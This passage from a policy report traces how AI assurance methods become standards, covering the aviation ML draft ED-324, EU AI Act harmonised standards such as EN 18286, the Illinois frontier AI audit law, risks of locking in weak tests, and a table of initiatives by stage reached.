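The committee has also narrowed the title from products "implementing AI" to equipment that uses machine learning, and replaced "process standard" with "considerations". The softer wording may not make the document weaker, because aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, also has "considerations" in its title, and regulators around the world accept it.

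The delay seems to come from the difficulty of the subject. Under DO-178C, developers of critical software trace their code back to written requirements, but a neural network's behaviour comes largely from its training data, so the committee has to decide what should replace that traceability. A lack of interested companies doesn't explain the delay, since the committee's chairs work for Airbus and Thales.

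Airbus and Thales were members of Confiance.ai, and in 2025 the committee's secretary worked for Collins Aerospace, which had taken part in DARPA's programme. This overlap doesn't show that the draft contains a method from either programme.

Aviation authorities will still have to decide whether to accept ED-324 once it is finished. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, has proposed AI rules that do not depend on a particular technology, and it would have to decide whether following ED-324 is an acceptable way to meet them. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* calls the proposed rules the first comprehensive attempt at a framework for all parts of aviation. In Britain, the MAA has already mentioned the committee's work as guidance to consider, although the main document was unfinished.

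### Where the AI Act's standards stand

The EU's AI Act gives standards unusual legal weight. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has requested to support a law. Once the Commission lists the standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a system which follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Companies can comply in other ways, but they then have to show for themselves that their systems meet those requirements.

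In May 2023, the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems in areas such as hiring now apply from December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2028.

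By October 2026 the Commission had listed one harmonised standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The process took almost three and a half years from the Commission's request, including three months between adoption and listing.

EN 18286 is a quality management standard that gives providers of AI systems a framework for governing, documenting and controlling a system over its life (CEN and CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). A carmaker's supplier could use it to decide who approves a new version of a sign-reading network and which records to keep. The supplier would still need a method to test whether the new version reads signs well enough.

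The standards closest to assurance research were still in development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an official list from Luxembourg. They include documents on evaluating computer vision, managing bias, checking datasets, cybersecurity and risk management. The committee had already published a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists, which are probably easier to agree on than how many signs a computer vision system may misread.

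The European Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. It directs developers to its code of practice, but according to European Parliament Research, only harmonised standards create a legal presumption of conformity.

### What audit laws will require

Laws can stop companies and regulators from waiting for each other by requiring a product check on a fixed date. The Illinois law on frontier AI, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls it the first state law to require such audits.

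An auditor has to decide what to examine and what counts as a failure. Suppose a developer says that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. One auditor might read the company's policy and interview its staff, while another might spend three weeks trying to get round the refusals. Both could sign an audit report, but the second would be much better evidence. The first auditor could charge less, so without an agreed method the developer has a reason to choose the weaker audit.

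The law therefore creates paying customers for audit methods. Auditors want a procedure they can defend if something goes wrong later, and developers want to know what they will have to provide. A centre that published a good procedure in 2027 could find users within a year.

Formal standards will probably come too late for the first audits. If a committee began work in January 2027 and took the European average of six years, developers would have gone through five annual audits, from 2028 to 2032, before it finished. If it took four years, as the Commission proposes, they would have gone through three. Meanwhile, auditors will rely on developers' own safety frameworks, codes of practice and methods devised by their own firms. These early audits could give a committee useful evidence, especially if two firms examined the same model by different methods and published their disagreements.

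### Standardising the wrong method

A standard can also make a bad method harder to remove. If a harmonised standard required only 98% accuracy, the weld camera in the German example would pass despite missing three of every 100 bad welds, and authorities would presume that it met the legal requirement. An inspector worried about the missed welds would have to overcome that presumption. Without the standard, the manufacturer would have to justify its choice of measure.

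The risk is greater when the technology changes faster than the committee can write a standard. If a test for frontier models stays informative for two years and a standard takes four, the test is out of date two years before the standard appears. A developer could then pass a test that no longer distinguishes safe models from dangerous ones, and a buyer who sees the certificate may not check any further.

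Committees can reduce this risk by standardising a procedure and keeping the individual tests in a separate list that experts update every year. The procedure might require developers to state the conditions in which a system will work, test it in the hardest of those conditions with data they haven't seen, and report the uncertainty in the result. SEMATECH's cost model has lasted partly because the standard specifies only the calculation. But a procedure can be too general. A developer can pass the Fraunhofer catalogue, for example, by choosing an easy target.

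Templates bring a similar risk. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing a safety argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, an argument written for a network that never changes could mislead an assessor if someone copied it for a model that changes every week. A standard should therefore state which systems its methods do not cover.

Rushing standards can also do harm. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted exceptional measures to have the key AI Act standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts already active on the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip its final vote if an earlier vote had gone well. These measures save months but give outsiders less opportunity to point out a weak test before it gains legal force. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman asked the Commission to make the development of these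 standards more transparent (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)).

The Commission's proposed reform would allow wider use of specifications written outside the official standards bodies, under certain conditions. It would also let companies use interim documents to support a claim of conformity while committees finish the full standard. According to EUbusiness, the European Parliament and the EU's member governments still have to consider the proposal. If they accept it, a research centre's method could gain legal weight years earlier. Fewer people would have tested the method by then, so interim documents should have an expiry date.

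### How far each case got

For each case, the table shows the furthest of the six stages that the evidence supports and how long the case took to reach it. These are selected cases, and several are too recent to judge, so they do not give a success rate. The table leaves out the Health Effects Institute because it studies pollution and doesn't write assurance methods for others to follow.

| Case and starting year | Furthest stage | Years from start to that stage |
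|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH's cost model (1990) | 5: buyers use the published standard | About 6 to publication |
| York's AMLAS (2018) | 5: regulators cite it, although it is not a formal standard | At most 7 |
| EU quality management standard for AI (2023) | 5: the Commission lists it | About 3½ |
| Japan's SAKURA (2018) | 4: published standard, ISO 34502 | About 4 |
| German specification for AI testing tools (2024) | 4: published, but with less standing than a full standard | About 2 |
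| SAE and EUROCAE committee (2019) | 3: main standard still a draft in late October 2026 | Began at this stage |
| Germany's PEGASUS (2016) | 2: public method, with related ideas in ISO 34502 | About 3 |
| Trusted Autonomous Systems' boat code (2018) | 2: public document | About 4 |
| DARPA's Assured Autonomy (2018) | 2: published methods and tools | About 2 |
| Fraunhofer's assessment catalogue (2019) | 2: public document | About 2 |
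| Confiance.ai (2021) | 2: public method and software | About 3 |
| Frontier Model Forum (2023) | 2: public reports on industry practice | About 2 |
| CAISSI and its predecessors (2023) | 1: working tests, but it has stopped publishing its research | Unclear |
| NIST AI Consortium (2024) | No finished method announced | None yet |
| Britain's Alignment Project (2025) | Too recent to judge | None yet |
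| Britain's Centre for AI Measurement and assurance consortium (2026) | Too recent to judge | None yet |
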